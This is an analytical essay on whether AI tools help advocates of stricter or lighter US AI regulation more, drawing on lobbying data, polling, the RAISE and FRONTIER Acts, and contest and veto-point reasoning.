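# Does AI Help One Side of the Fight over AI Rules? Policy Drafting, Advocacy and Publicity

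## What it would mean for AI to help one side of a policy contest

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company practices that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is still unsettled in the United States. Several states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, but Congress has passed no comprehensive law, and state and federal lawmakers disagree about who should write the rules. Lobbyists, campaigners, company lawyers and officials all try to shape the outcome, and they can now use AI to draft a bill, write to a senator or argue with a voter. Can AI still shift the rules in one direction when anyone can buy access to much the same systems?

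### Drafting, advocacy and publicity

Most of the work of changing a rule is drafting, advocacy or publicity. Drafting means writing legal text (bills, amendments, regulations) and the briefs that explain or attack it. A whole dispute can be about a few words. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, originally contained a clause to stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trahan published a summary in which the clause instead set a minimum, letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. For a state with a strict law, that reverses the clause's effect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,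 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of the month.

Advocacy means contacting policymakers directly through meetings, letters, petitions and formal comments on proposed regulations. In 2025, three nonprofits gathered more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to MacKenzie's *ARI, Accountable Tech, and Public Citizen announce 25,000 petitions*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, though nobody can say how much the petitions influenced the vote.

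Publicity, which includes adverts, articles and conversations with voters, is aimed at the public and reaches lawmakers only indirectly. In November 2025, for instance, the nonprofit Build American AI began a $10 million advertising campaign for what its director called "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo.

The distinction between drafting, advocacy and publicity matters because AI may not help equally with all three. A drafter needs precise wording and a legislator willing to introduce it. An advocate needs an official's scarce attention, and a publicist has to shift many people's opinions slightly. A tool that writes quickly removes a different share of the difficulty of each task.

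### The two sides and what they want

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, shows what the sides are fighting over. Its final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, those companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for large developers run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

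The stricter-rules side wants more binding oversight of this kind. One of its main funding groups is Public First Action, a nonprofit headed by former congressman Brad Carson. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, gave the group $20 million in February and listed their shared aims: transparency from the companies building the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and opposition to pre-emption (a national law overriding state laws on the same subject) unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. When it made a second donation in July, Anthropic (2026) argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm.

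The side that favors lighter rules wants fewer or looser obligations, usually under one national framework that overrides state rules. Its main funding group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that the group promised at its launch to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China gain the lead in AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the group's co-leader Josh Vlasto describing the goal as a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, wins the race against China and protects children, users and communities.

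These labels are rough. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto cited his group's support for the RAISE Act as proof that it does not oppose state laws as such. But Leading the Future also fought the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive version. Governor Kathy Hochul had amended that version in what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called "a complete rewrite", though legislators won back some of what they had lost, including the 72-hour deadline. Carson told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Much of the dispute is therefore about how strong a national law must be before it may replace state laws.

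Many supporters of stricter rules think the current offers fall well short. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a joint letter signed by more than 130 organisations, praised the draft bill's transparency provisions but urged Congress to reject it because it would also ban state regulation. The disagreement does not follow party lines. Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, opposes broad pre-emption, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The National Governors Association wants Washington to handle national-scale risks and states to govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

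AI companies are on both sides, so the contest is not between an industry that owns the tools and critics who lack them. Leading the Future's donors include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reported that Meta has its own committees for state races. Anthropic's support for Public First Action now totals $40 million, which the group may spend on public education and policy work but not on electing candidates. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google have also given.

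### Uplift and differential uplift

Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than without it. If a small advocacy group can send out ten briefing notes a month without AI and a hundred of the same quality with it, its uplift on briefing notes is tenfold. Differential uplift is the difference between the two sides' uplift, and it determines whether AI shifts the outcome.

Suppose a committee aide has time to read six notes a month about a bill. Each side sends ten and she picks at random, so on average she reads three from each. Then both sides adopt AI and each send a hundred. The aide still reads six, on average three from each side. Both sides have a tenfold uplift, but the differential uplift is zero and the outcome for the bill doesn't change.

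Now suppose that one side sends a hundred notes and the other fifty. The aide reads four from the first and two from the second. The second side has lost ground even though it sends five times as many notes as before.

Uplift also needs to be counted as a multiple, not as a number of extra notes. If one side started with twenty notes and the other with ten, and AI multiplied both by ten, the larger side would add 180 notes and the smaller 90, but the aide's reading would still split four to two. A big organisation that produces a lot of AI-written material has therefore not necessarily gained on its rival.

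The example assumes that the aide reads at random, that she has no AI to help her read, and that the notes do not get better or worse. These are strong assumptions, and dropping any of them can change the result. Economists would frame the question of whether the effects really cancel in terms of a contest model, where each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. The disagreement over that question is mostly about assumptions like these.

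Even with equal access to AI, one side may gain more than the other. Suppose one side works mainly through private meetings and the other mainly through letters, and AI speeds up letter-writing tenfold but does little for meetings. The letter-writers then gain far more from the same subscription. An AI drafter may also add little for a side that already employs excellent lawyers. So AI can in principle help one side more than the other, but it is hard to find out whether it does, by how much and for whom.

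### Differential technology development, applied to politics

Comparing two gains, instead of adding them up, is an older idea in the study of dangerous technology. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to ban completely, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom also observed that a development which advances offence and defence equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries make it, in which case it can widen their lead.

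Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development*. Their principle is to reduce risk by changing the relative timing of technologies, as governments have done by advancing low-emission technology ahead of its more polluting rivals. In their summary of the paper, they also saw merit in extending the idea from technologies to methods and the design of institutions. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied it to uses of AI. They argued that speeding up a protective capability by even a few months could matter if it comes into use before the dangerous capability it guards against.

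In politics, the corresponding question is whether AI speeds up the work of protecting people from AI more than the work of weakening that protection. The analogy is useful but imperfect. A funder can pay for a vaccine and not a pathogen because they are different objects, but a model that can write a tight incident-reporting clause can also write the loophole if instructed to. Favouring the protective use therefore means favouring certain users or tasks, which is much more contentious than funding vaccines.

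Politics is also more competitive. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended building tools partly because many people can do it in parallel, without "jostling for position around a small number of important levers". Lobbying over a bill is that kind of jostling, and one side's gain is largely, though perhaps not wholly, the other's loss. In a podcast conversation about the same work, Vaintrob suggested that even partisan AI advice to policymakers could be a massive improvement, since no party benefits when its own voters die in a pandemic. If that holds for AI rules, helping both sides equally could leave the balance of power unchanged and still produce better laws, with fewer errors that neither side wanted. But the pandemic is an easier case, because the sides in the AI dispute disagree about facts and about who should bear the costs.

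A bigger gap in the analogy is that much of the argument over AI rules is about which side is the protective one, whereas everyone knows which side that is with pathogens.

### Stricter and safer

A stricter rule puts more obligations or heavier penalties on developers, while a safer rule lowers the expected harm from AI. A rule can be one without the other, but the two often go together, and advocates of stricter rules base their case on the claim that at present they mostly do.

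If New York tripled the fines in the RAISE Act, the law would be stricter, but it would still not cover a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations. Nor would the higher fines put pressure on a young company with $400 million in revenue. If such a company trains a model above the threshold, it must report incidents, but the act's fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. If the next dangerous model came from such a company, the higher fines would apply to the wrong firms.

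A lighter rule could be safer than a flat ban on releasing any model that can find serious software flaws in bulk. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic released it only to a limited set of cyber defenders so that they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. A flat ban would have blocked those repairs, and if a developer elsewhere then built a comparable model, the flaws would still have been there for attackers to exploit. A rule that permits restricted release looks better here, at least if someone enforces the restriction. Anthropic restricted its release voluntarily, and another company might not.

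People who favor lighter rules also make safety arguments, which deserve to be considered as such. The most prominent concerns China. Rules that slow only American developers could give the lead to others who take less care. Bostrom raised the same problem in 2002, when he asked how much safety a majority of countries would gain by banning a destructive technology if less scrupulous countries went ahead with it. The argument is stronger against rules that slow developers more, so it is strong against a long pause and much weaker against a requirement to publish a safety framework. Anthropic also cites the American lead when it argues for chip export controls.

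Other arguments concern the quality of state laws. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that lawmakers should settle what an AI audit measures before relying on one, and that inconsistent rules could drive smaller services out of some states. This camp also includes child protection advocates. The head of Stop Child Predators signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) alongside free-market groups.

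The "patchwork" complaint is stronger for some laws than for others. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the main ones: New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois adds independent audits. That means more paperwork, but a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor can probably satisfy all three. The RAISE Act even allows the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent. A commentary in Fortune (2026) dismisses the patchwork worry and describes the state laws as increasingly functioning as national standards. That reply seems mostly right for frontier safety laws, but it does not address Schruers's age-check example, where obeying one requirement makes it harder to obey another.

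## The case that AI helps those who want stricter AI rules

Some supporters of stricter rules expect AI to help their side. They argue, roughly, that AI can do part of the work of governing AI, and that people can develop the tools for that work sooner than the market would. They also argue that cheap labour is most valuable to small, overstretched movements like the AI safety movement. And they say the public already wants more regulation, so anything that conveys public opinion to lawmakers will help them.

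No single writer seems to have made the whole argument. The first half comes from researchers who were asking how society could handle AI well, which is a different question from how one lobby could beat another. Much of the difficulty lies in getting from the first question to the second.

### AI can help to govern AI

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes the general case in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*. He claims only that AI can help by "more than zero", and he rejects the stronger slogan that good people with AI will always beat bad people with AI. For example, better vaccines will not stop a fast outbreak if nobody can distribute them in time, so society will also need physical defences such as ventilation.

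Brundage starts with what AI already does. Companies use AI systems to look for flaws in other systems' reasoning, watch for misuse and supply some of the feedback that trains new models. In one investigation of disinformation campaigns, OpenAI's security staff used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise what the hostile accounts had written. In software security, Brundage could cite at least one documented case, when he wrote, of a language model helping to find a flaw in real code. Claude Mythos Preview has since found thousands, which strengthens this part of his argument. He suspects that similar uses exist in other parts of governance, since he sees nothing obviously special about safety and security.

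Whether a clause in a bill is a flaw often depends on who is reading it, whereas anyone can test a suspected software flaw by running the code. Companies adopted most of these uses before any law required them to, so a lobbyist for lighter rules could present the same list as evidence that firms police themselves well enough.

Brundage's next reason is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. If a model is trained with 10^26 operations, the RAISE Act's threshold, and answering one page-long question takes 10^15, which is plausible for a large model, then the computing power used in training could answer about a hundred billion questions. So when a developer finishes the first model of a new generation, enormous numbers of copies of older models can already be examining it. In Brundage's phrase, "old AIs can gang up on new AIs". Overseers could also use that computing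 power on one hard question, by asking a model thousands or millions of times or letting it reason at great length. A system trained specifically to detect deception might also do so better than a more capable general model.

The same gap is also a danger, as he says himself, because whoever trains an unsafe model can immediately run huge numbers of copies on the same machines. His argument works only if a sizeable share of the world's computing power goes to oversight rather than to homework help and advertising, and he doesn't claim to know how to ensure that. One obvious way is to require it by law, but then the argument partly assumes the political victory it was supposed to make easier. For campaigners, the gap simply means that a five-person group can rent a model that cost a fortune to build without ever paying for training, and its opponents can do the same.

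The last reason is that AI could improve human decisions. Brundage describes a mediator AI that takes confidential information from both sides and suggests the best compromise by criteria they have agreed on. Each side could first use its own AI systems to scrutinise the mediator. Legislators from different parties might use one to find common ground on AI and jobs, or governments to negotiate a safety agreement. Adviser AIs would help officials avoid groupthink, and would get extra computing power for the highest-stakes choices. Simulator AIs would test officials' assumptions by playing out how people might react to a situation nobody has faced before. Brundage called all of these quite speculative, because nobody was treating them as urgent.

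Brundage's reasons support the claim that AI could make regulation safer, but not necessarily stricter. An effective AI mediator in the dispute over whether the FRONTIER Act should set a minimum or a ceiling for state laws would presumably look for a compromise, and a good AI adviser might tell a senator that a popular safety clause would do nothing. The argument favors the stricter-rules side only if stricter rules are mostly the safer ones at present and better-informed lawmakers would therefore choose them, which assumes that truth has some advantage in politics.

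### The tools can arrive sooner

AI tools for governance may come too late to matter. In their Forethought essay, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt described tools whose development people could deliberately speed up. Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and agree on facts, for example by forecasting the effects of new technologies, checking claims or rating how reliable sources are. Coordination tools help people who distrust each other reach an agreement and keep it. An automated negotiator could examine far more possible deals than a human team has time for, and an automated inspector could confirm that a country was obeying a treaty without revealing anything else it saw.

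The inspector probably bears most directly on the dispute over AI rules. A cheap and trusted way to check on other countries would weaken the argument that strict American rules hand the lead to less careful developers abroad. It is harder to think of a tool that would weaken the case for strict rules as much, though a reliable test showing a new model was harmless might come close.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested several ways to speed such tools up. People can collect the specialised data a tool needs, such as a set of known decision-making errors for a system meant to prevent them. They can write benchmarks, which give developers a target to train towards. They can also build software around existing models, persuade whoever controls computing power to set some aside, or fix ordinary obstacles such as a bad interface or a lack of trust. A small team can do much of this without permission,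 whereas delaying a harmful tool more often needs wide agreement. They recommended that around 30% of the people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) make this a focus now, and thought that more than half might eventually do so. They also warned that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power.

One reader of the essay, who put the right share closer to 5%, replied that business will build most of these tools anyway. Politicians would want forecasts of which policies will be popular, and companies would pay for help in negotiating mergers. On this view, the neglected area is automated work on AI safety, governance and strategy, where there is less money to be made. A system that did this work would need to learn from the meeting notes, early drafts and finished reports of people already in the field, and from their judgement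 of its outputs. But the same reader doubted that even this needed much work in advance, since hardly anyone deletes old documents and organisations could hand them over when needed.

The argument about business also applies to safety research. Whichever company is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in that research, so perhaps the market will supply it too. The proposal was always about timing. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that market forces may swamp a charitable investment, but adds that the market might take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose tools with few paying customers. It also addresses the worry that such work speeds up AI in general. The effect is probably very small for negotiation tools, but automating research in one field could spill over into others, in which case the speed-up counts as a cost.

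The reader's objection narrows the premise but does not refute it. Most companies want to buy something very different from a tool that drafts and analyses AI rules, so a few determined people could plausibly get one built earlier than it otherwise would be. A lead of a few months matters in politics only if lawmakers are deciding something in those months, and in 2026 they often were. But the lead would be hard to keep. Once the tool is public, a trade association can use it to analyse a bill just as well, and keeping it private would deny legislators most of the benefit.

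### Cheap labour helps the understaffed side most

The claim about staffing comes from *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of essays by an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, a small American group that lobbied for binding safety rules. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, the writer counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Managers and support staff were divided between the two groups. The writer admitted making snap judgements about whom to include, but was confident that the true ratio was between three and four.

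The essays explain the problem with this ratio by comparing it to a building crew. A full-time surveyor helps a crew of 1,000 build faster, but on a crew of two, a full-time surveyor leaves only one person to put up walls. Researchers are like the surveyors, and with so few advocates to use their work, good ideas become what the writer called "orphaned policies", which nobody has written out in full or taken to a politician. One post listed eleven such policies. For example, nobody had written a sample clause committing AI companies to share windfall profits, or a letter assuring companies that they could meet to agree on safety standards without breaking competition law.

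AI looks like a remedy for this problem. A useful bill can be three pages long, and a current model could probably draft bills for all eleven ideas in an afternoon. An office that has never employed a legislative drafter gains a new ability, while a large trade association can only do faster what it could already do.

A small group gains proportionally more from AI than a large one if AI adds a fixed amount of work, but not if it multiplies the work already done. If AI adds the equivalent of five assistants to any group, a group of ten gains 50% and a group of a hundred gains 5%, so the small group catches up a little. If AI instead doubles what each person can do, the ratio between the groups does not change. AI seems to add a fixed amount where a group lacks a skill altogether, and to multiply output where staff have to direct and check its work, because a bigger staff can direct more of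 it. In most advocacy work, AI's effect is probably closer to multiplying.

The essays themselves contain an objection to this case. The writer describes good advocacy as largely a matter of meeting people. A full-time advocate practises the same pitch many times, watches politicians' faces to see which version works, keeps up with hundreds of congressional staff and ideally has an office near the Capitol. The movement was already producing more good ideas than it could bring to decision-makers, so AI that supplies more drafts and analysis would add to that surplus. It might still help by freeing researchers to go and talk to officials, as the writer wanted, although the writer also doubted that most researchers have the temperament for it.

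The ratio also compares two groups on the same side and leaves out people who lobby for lighter rules, so it can't show that the side that wants stricter rules is the understaffed one.

The counts are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated them with the same method. The figure of fewer than 60 advocates is probably too low. The original count covered only people whose public profiles mentioned AI governance, so it would have missed many of the organisations that signed the letter against the Great American AI Act. It also left out the Center for AI Policy's own ten staff. Anthropic has since put money into Public First Action. But funding and signatures don't necessarily mean more full-time advocates. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, an essay from 2026, says that almost no major AI safety organisation has done any coalition-building or activism, and that until recently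 the protest group PauseAI was the only exception its writer knew of. At the time, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. The lighter-rules side has also grown richer, so the gap between the sides may not have narrowed even if the number of advocates has risen several times over.

### The public already leans towards regulation

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) surveyed 2,980 Americans in October 2026, and 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The figure was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans, and 73% even among people who use AI every day. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12%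 wanted less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a national survey from September, 71% preferred candidates who favour stricter AI guardrails.

Public support for stricter rules also holds up against some counterarguments. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters, presenting regulation together with the argument against it. They chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but other pollsters get results in the same direction. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a survey of 2,702 registered voters, found that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that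 the United States might lose its lead as a result.

If AI makes it easy for ordinary people to write to a senator, and the new writers resemble the people in the Navigator poll, they will be more than five times as likely to ask for more regulation as for less. A campaigner for lighter rules can use the same tool, but has to find supporters among the 12% who want less regulation.

However, new letter writers will be the people who care most or whom somebody has organised, not a random sample. An organisation with enough money can find plenty of willing writers in 12% of a country. So how strongly people feel matters as much as what they tell a pollster.

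By that measure the case is weaker, though it is getting stronger. In the Navigator poll, 21% placed AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. An older essay, *Public Anti-AI Sentiment Can Be Useful*, argued that the public's dislike of AI could help AI safety, but acknowledged that fewer than 0.5% of Americans named the advance of computers and technology as the country's most important problem. By 2026 the interviewer in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* thought the issue felt very different than it had six months before.

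The November elections can be read either way. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% of voters in an NBC poll called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, and campaign staff in both parties said that attacks on them were doing badly with voters. Then the side opposed to data centers won 39 of 41 local ballot measures, and a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Yet Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to attack. This is plausible but a guess.

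Anger at data centers is also not quite the same as wanting rules for AI developers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views. Of these, 28% raised harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. We can't infer from someone's worry about a local river whether they want developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Answers also depend on the options offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% once the pollsters offered standards as an alternative.

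Opponents of regulation can also find poll results to amplify. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that in a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 adults, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI, while 59% distrusted companies. An advert that asks whether Washington should be in charge of AI would appeal to a distrust that most respondents already share. Supporters of stricter rules can answer that most people seem to want somebody else to do the regulating. In the Navigator poll, 48% picked independent experts as one of the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

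People with strong feelings about AI are mostly worried about it. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. The public's lean towards regulation seems real and increasingly strong, but it is vague enough that either side could steer it towards quite different laws.

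### How stricter-rules groups use AI

Hardly any groups that want stricter AI rules seem to have published an account of using AI to draft a bill, contact officials or produce adverts, though a group could do so without announcing it. The Center for AI Policy essays come closest to a public recommendation, suggesting that researchers who want to write their first bill ask a language model to review it and suggest edits. One supporter of AI safety has described recording long voice notes, transcribing them and having a model write from the transcripts. Neither example includes any measure of the result.

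Supporters disagree more openly about whether a flood of AI-written material on AI risk would help. Enthusiasts argue that people have to meet an idea several times before it sinks in, and that a campaign can achieve this with a few pieces that everyone reads or with many pieces that each reach some of the audience. Human writers struggle to produce that many, they say, but a carefully supervised "swarm" of AI writers could do it easily, starting with social media. Sceptics answer that the movement lacks excellent writing, not writing in general, and that a handful of magazine articles or a good documentary would do more. This exchange took place when GPT-4o was a leading model, so doubts about how well AI writes have probably weakened since. The enthusiasts also worried that officials and experts might come to associate AI safety with spam and bad reasoning.

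Some of the doubts are more about the message than about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about extinction will not build the movement that safety policy needs. If so, using AI to produce more of that talk would be fairly useless. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, opposes deliberately building a popular movement at all. The danger on this view is astroturfing, or making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Local residents who come to a hearing on their own initiative lose credibility if opponents can plausibly say that a funder put them up to it, and that accusation is easier to make when everyone knows that AI could have written their letters. A trade association runs less of this risk because nobody mistakes its letters for spontaneous public opinion.

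## The case that AI helps those who want lighter AI rules

A trade association usually has advantages over a protest group. Its staff includes people who know the committee aides by name, its members can pay for advertising, and in Congress it often gets what it wants when no bill passes. People who expect AI to help the side that wants lighter rules start from these advantages. Once everybody can produce a competent briefing note in a minute, they argue, the note matters less than who can get it read, who can pay to spread the message, and who only has to block a bill rather than pass one.

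The 2026 midterm elections were a rough test of the part of this argument about money, and that part held up less well than the rest.

### Staff and airtime

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Of the 100 organisations that hired the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or corporate trade groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce came first with 91 lobbyists, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

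Federal lobbyists must regularly file reports naming their clients and topics. Tanglis and O'Grady searched these reports for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms, and counted every lobbyist who mentioned any of them during the year. About 90% had mentioned AI itself. Because one lobbyist can work for several clients, they also counted each pairing of lobbyist and client. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 figure, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the rest.

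The 82 to 18 split doesn't measure the relative strength of the two sides, because the search picked up the topics of lobbying and not the positions taken. Netflix and the American Hospital Association are among the thirty or so biggest employers of AI lobbyists, and a film company may well want tougher rules on what AI developers can copy. Anthropic gives millions to the stricter-rules side but also belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose lobbyists are counted on the corporate side. Public Citizen itself wants stricter rules, so it has a reason to make the industry look large, though the filings are public and anyone can repeat the search.

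The filings are also vague. The blogger cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, looked at one from late 2024, in which Microsoft paid a Washington firm $60,000 to lobby on AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy and several other issues. Outsiders can't tell how much of that work was about AI. A lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else all year. The counts can also miss AI lobbying, since someone lobbying for data centers may have written only "energy infrastructure".

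Even with generous allowances for all this, the lighter-rules side probably has far more people in Washington. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reported that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The Center for AI Policy essays found fewer than sixty full-time advocates for AI governance in the country.

But the side with more people pulls ahead only if it also gains more from AI per person. That could happen with tools that are expensive to build and cheap to use. A trade association might pay for a system that reads every bill in fifty state legislatures, matches each one to its members' interests and drafts an objection the same day. The system costs the same whether five people use it or ninety, and a five-person group may not be able to afford it. General-purpose models can do more and more of this work for the price of a subscription,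 though, so I'd guess this advantage is shrinking.

Advertising is different because cheaper production doesn't widen a rich group's lead. Suppose an advert costs $50,000 to make, and a rich group has $1 million to spend while a poor one has $60,000. Without AI, the rich group can buy $950,000 of airtime and the poor one $10,000, which is about 1% of the total. If AI makes production free, they can buy $1 million and $60,000, and the poor group's share rises to nearly 6%. AI helps the poor group more because production had taken most of its budget, but the rich group keeps most of its lead because airtime costs the same as before.

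### Access that AI cannot supply

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, both affiliated with Harvard, made an early version of the argument about access. In March 2023, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, they warned that AI could propose policies, assess their consequences and plan how to turn them into law. They worried most about microlegislation, small and hard-to-spot changes to legal text that serve a narrow interest. They also expected lobbyists who had focused on Congress or a single state to spread into many state and local legislatures at once. They thought AI could not yet supply access and financing, which depend on personal relationships. Schneier added that wealthy interests might be best placed to use AI tools both to write microlegislation and to detect it.

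Sanders and Schneier were making a forecast and had not seen any lobbying firm use AI in this way. Models have since become much better at the work on their first list. That makes the second list more important, because a model can draft a fundraising letter but fundraising still requires donors with money.

This could matter even when both sides have the same tools. The committee aide who reads six notes a month could pick them at random from twenty, but if both sides increase their output tenfold and she receives two hundred, she is more likely to open the ones from people she knows. If one side's lobbyists have been meeting her for years, she might now read five of their notes and one from the other side, instead of three from each.

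The blogger cainhillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* summarises a 2006 political science theory by Hall and Deardorff, in which lobbyists use that familiarity mostly to subsidise their allies. They give research and draft text to legislators who already agree with them, and seldom try to convert opponents or buy votes. The legislators use this material without much checking because they share the lobbyists' aims, which helps explain why lobbyists sometimes write whole sections of bills.

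If Hall and Deardorff are right, AI could weaken the richer side's position. Legislators accept a lobbyist's technical material largely because their own staff lack the time or expertise to produce it. An office with a good model needs that material less, so the side that had been giving the most would lose the most. This argument holds only if staff trust a model's analysis of a bill as much as they trust a familiar person's. They may not, especially when the model and the lobbyist disagree, because they can blame the lobbyist for a mistake.

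People can also get access without money. A parent who believes that a chatbot harmed a child can probably get a meeting that a software company would struggle to arrange. And in 2026 the side that wanted stricter rules had plenty of money for donations, though not for lobbyists.

### Blocking is easier than passing

A federal bill has to get through a committee and a vote in each chamber, usually clear a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, and then get the president's signature. Political scientists call these steps veto points because a bill that fails at any of them normally dies.

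Suppose a bill must pass six stages and has a 70% chance at each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 12% chance of becoming law. Supporters who make success certain at one stage raise that chance to only 17%, while opponents who block the bill at one stage reduce it to zero. Real stages are not independent, since a bill that wins easily in committee will tend to do well on the floor, but opponents still need to block it at only one stage, and they can choose which.

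"AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future spokesman Jesse Hunt said after the midterms, in a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried. He was urging his opponents to build a broad coalition, but the same threshold means his donors need only 41 senators to block a bill.

Some evidence suggests the advantage is large. In research by Mahoney that cainhillier summarises, 81% of American advocates who defended the status quo reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those who wanted change. The advocates judged their own success, and the research predates today's AI tools. Mahoney also found that 70% of advocates failed completely when two camps were in conflict, compared with 30% when they were the only voice. Because AI rules are highly contested, cainhillier expects both sides to miss most of their goals in Congress, which would suit the side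 that is content with few federal rules fairly well.

AI might strengthen the defenders further, because raising an objection takes less work than answering it. For example, an opponent could take a minute to write a memo arguing that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would force companies to report before they understood what had happened. A serious answer means finding out how long such investigations take, looking at deadlines in other industries and perhaps redrafting the clause. With a model, an opponent can produce twenty such objections in an afternoon, and some of them will be good. A legislator who is unsure which ones are good has a respectable reason to wait, which is what the opponent wants.

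But a model can also check objections faster than a person can. Whether AI makes it relatively easier to raise doubts depends on whether it speeds up writing objections more than answering them. Answering a claim about what a clause says is now nearly as quick as writing it. Answering a prediction about what a rule would do to an industry in five years takes longer, and much of the argument over AI rules consists of such predictions.

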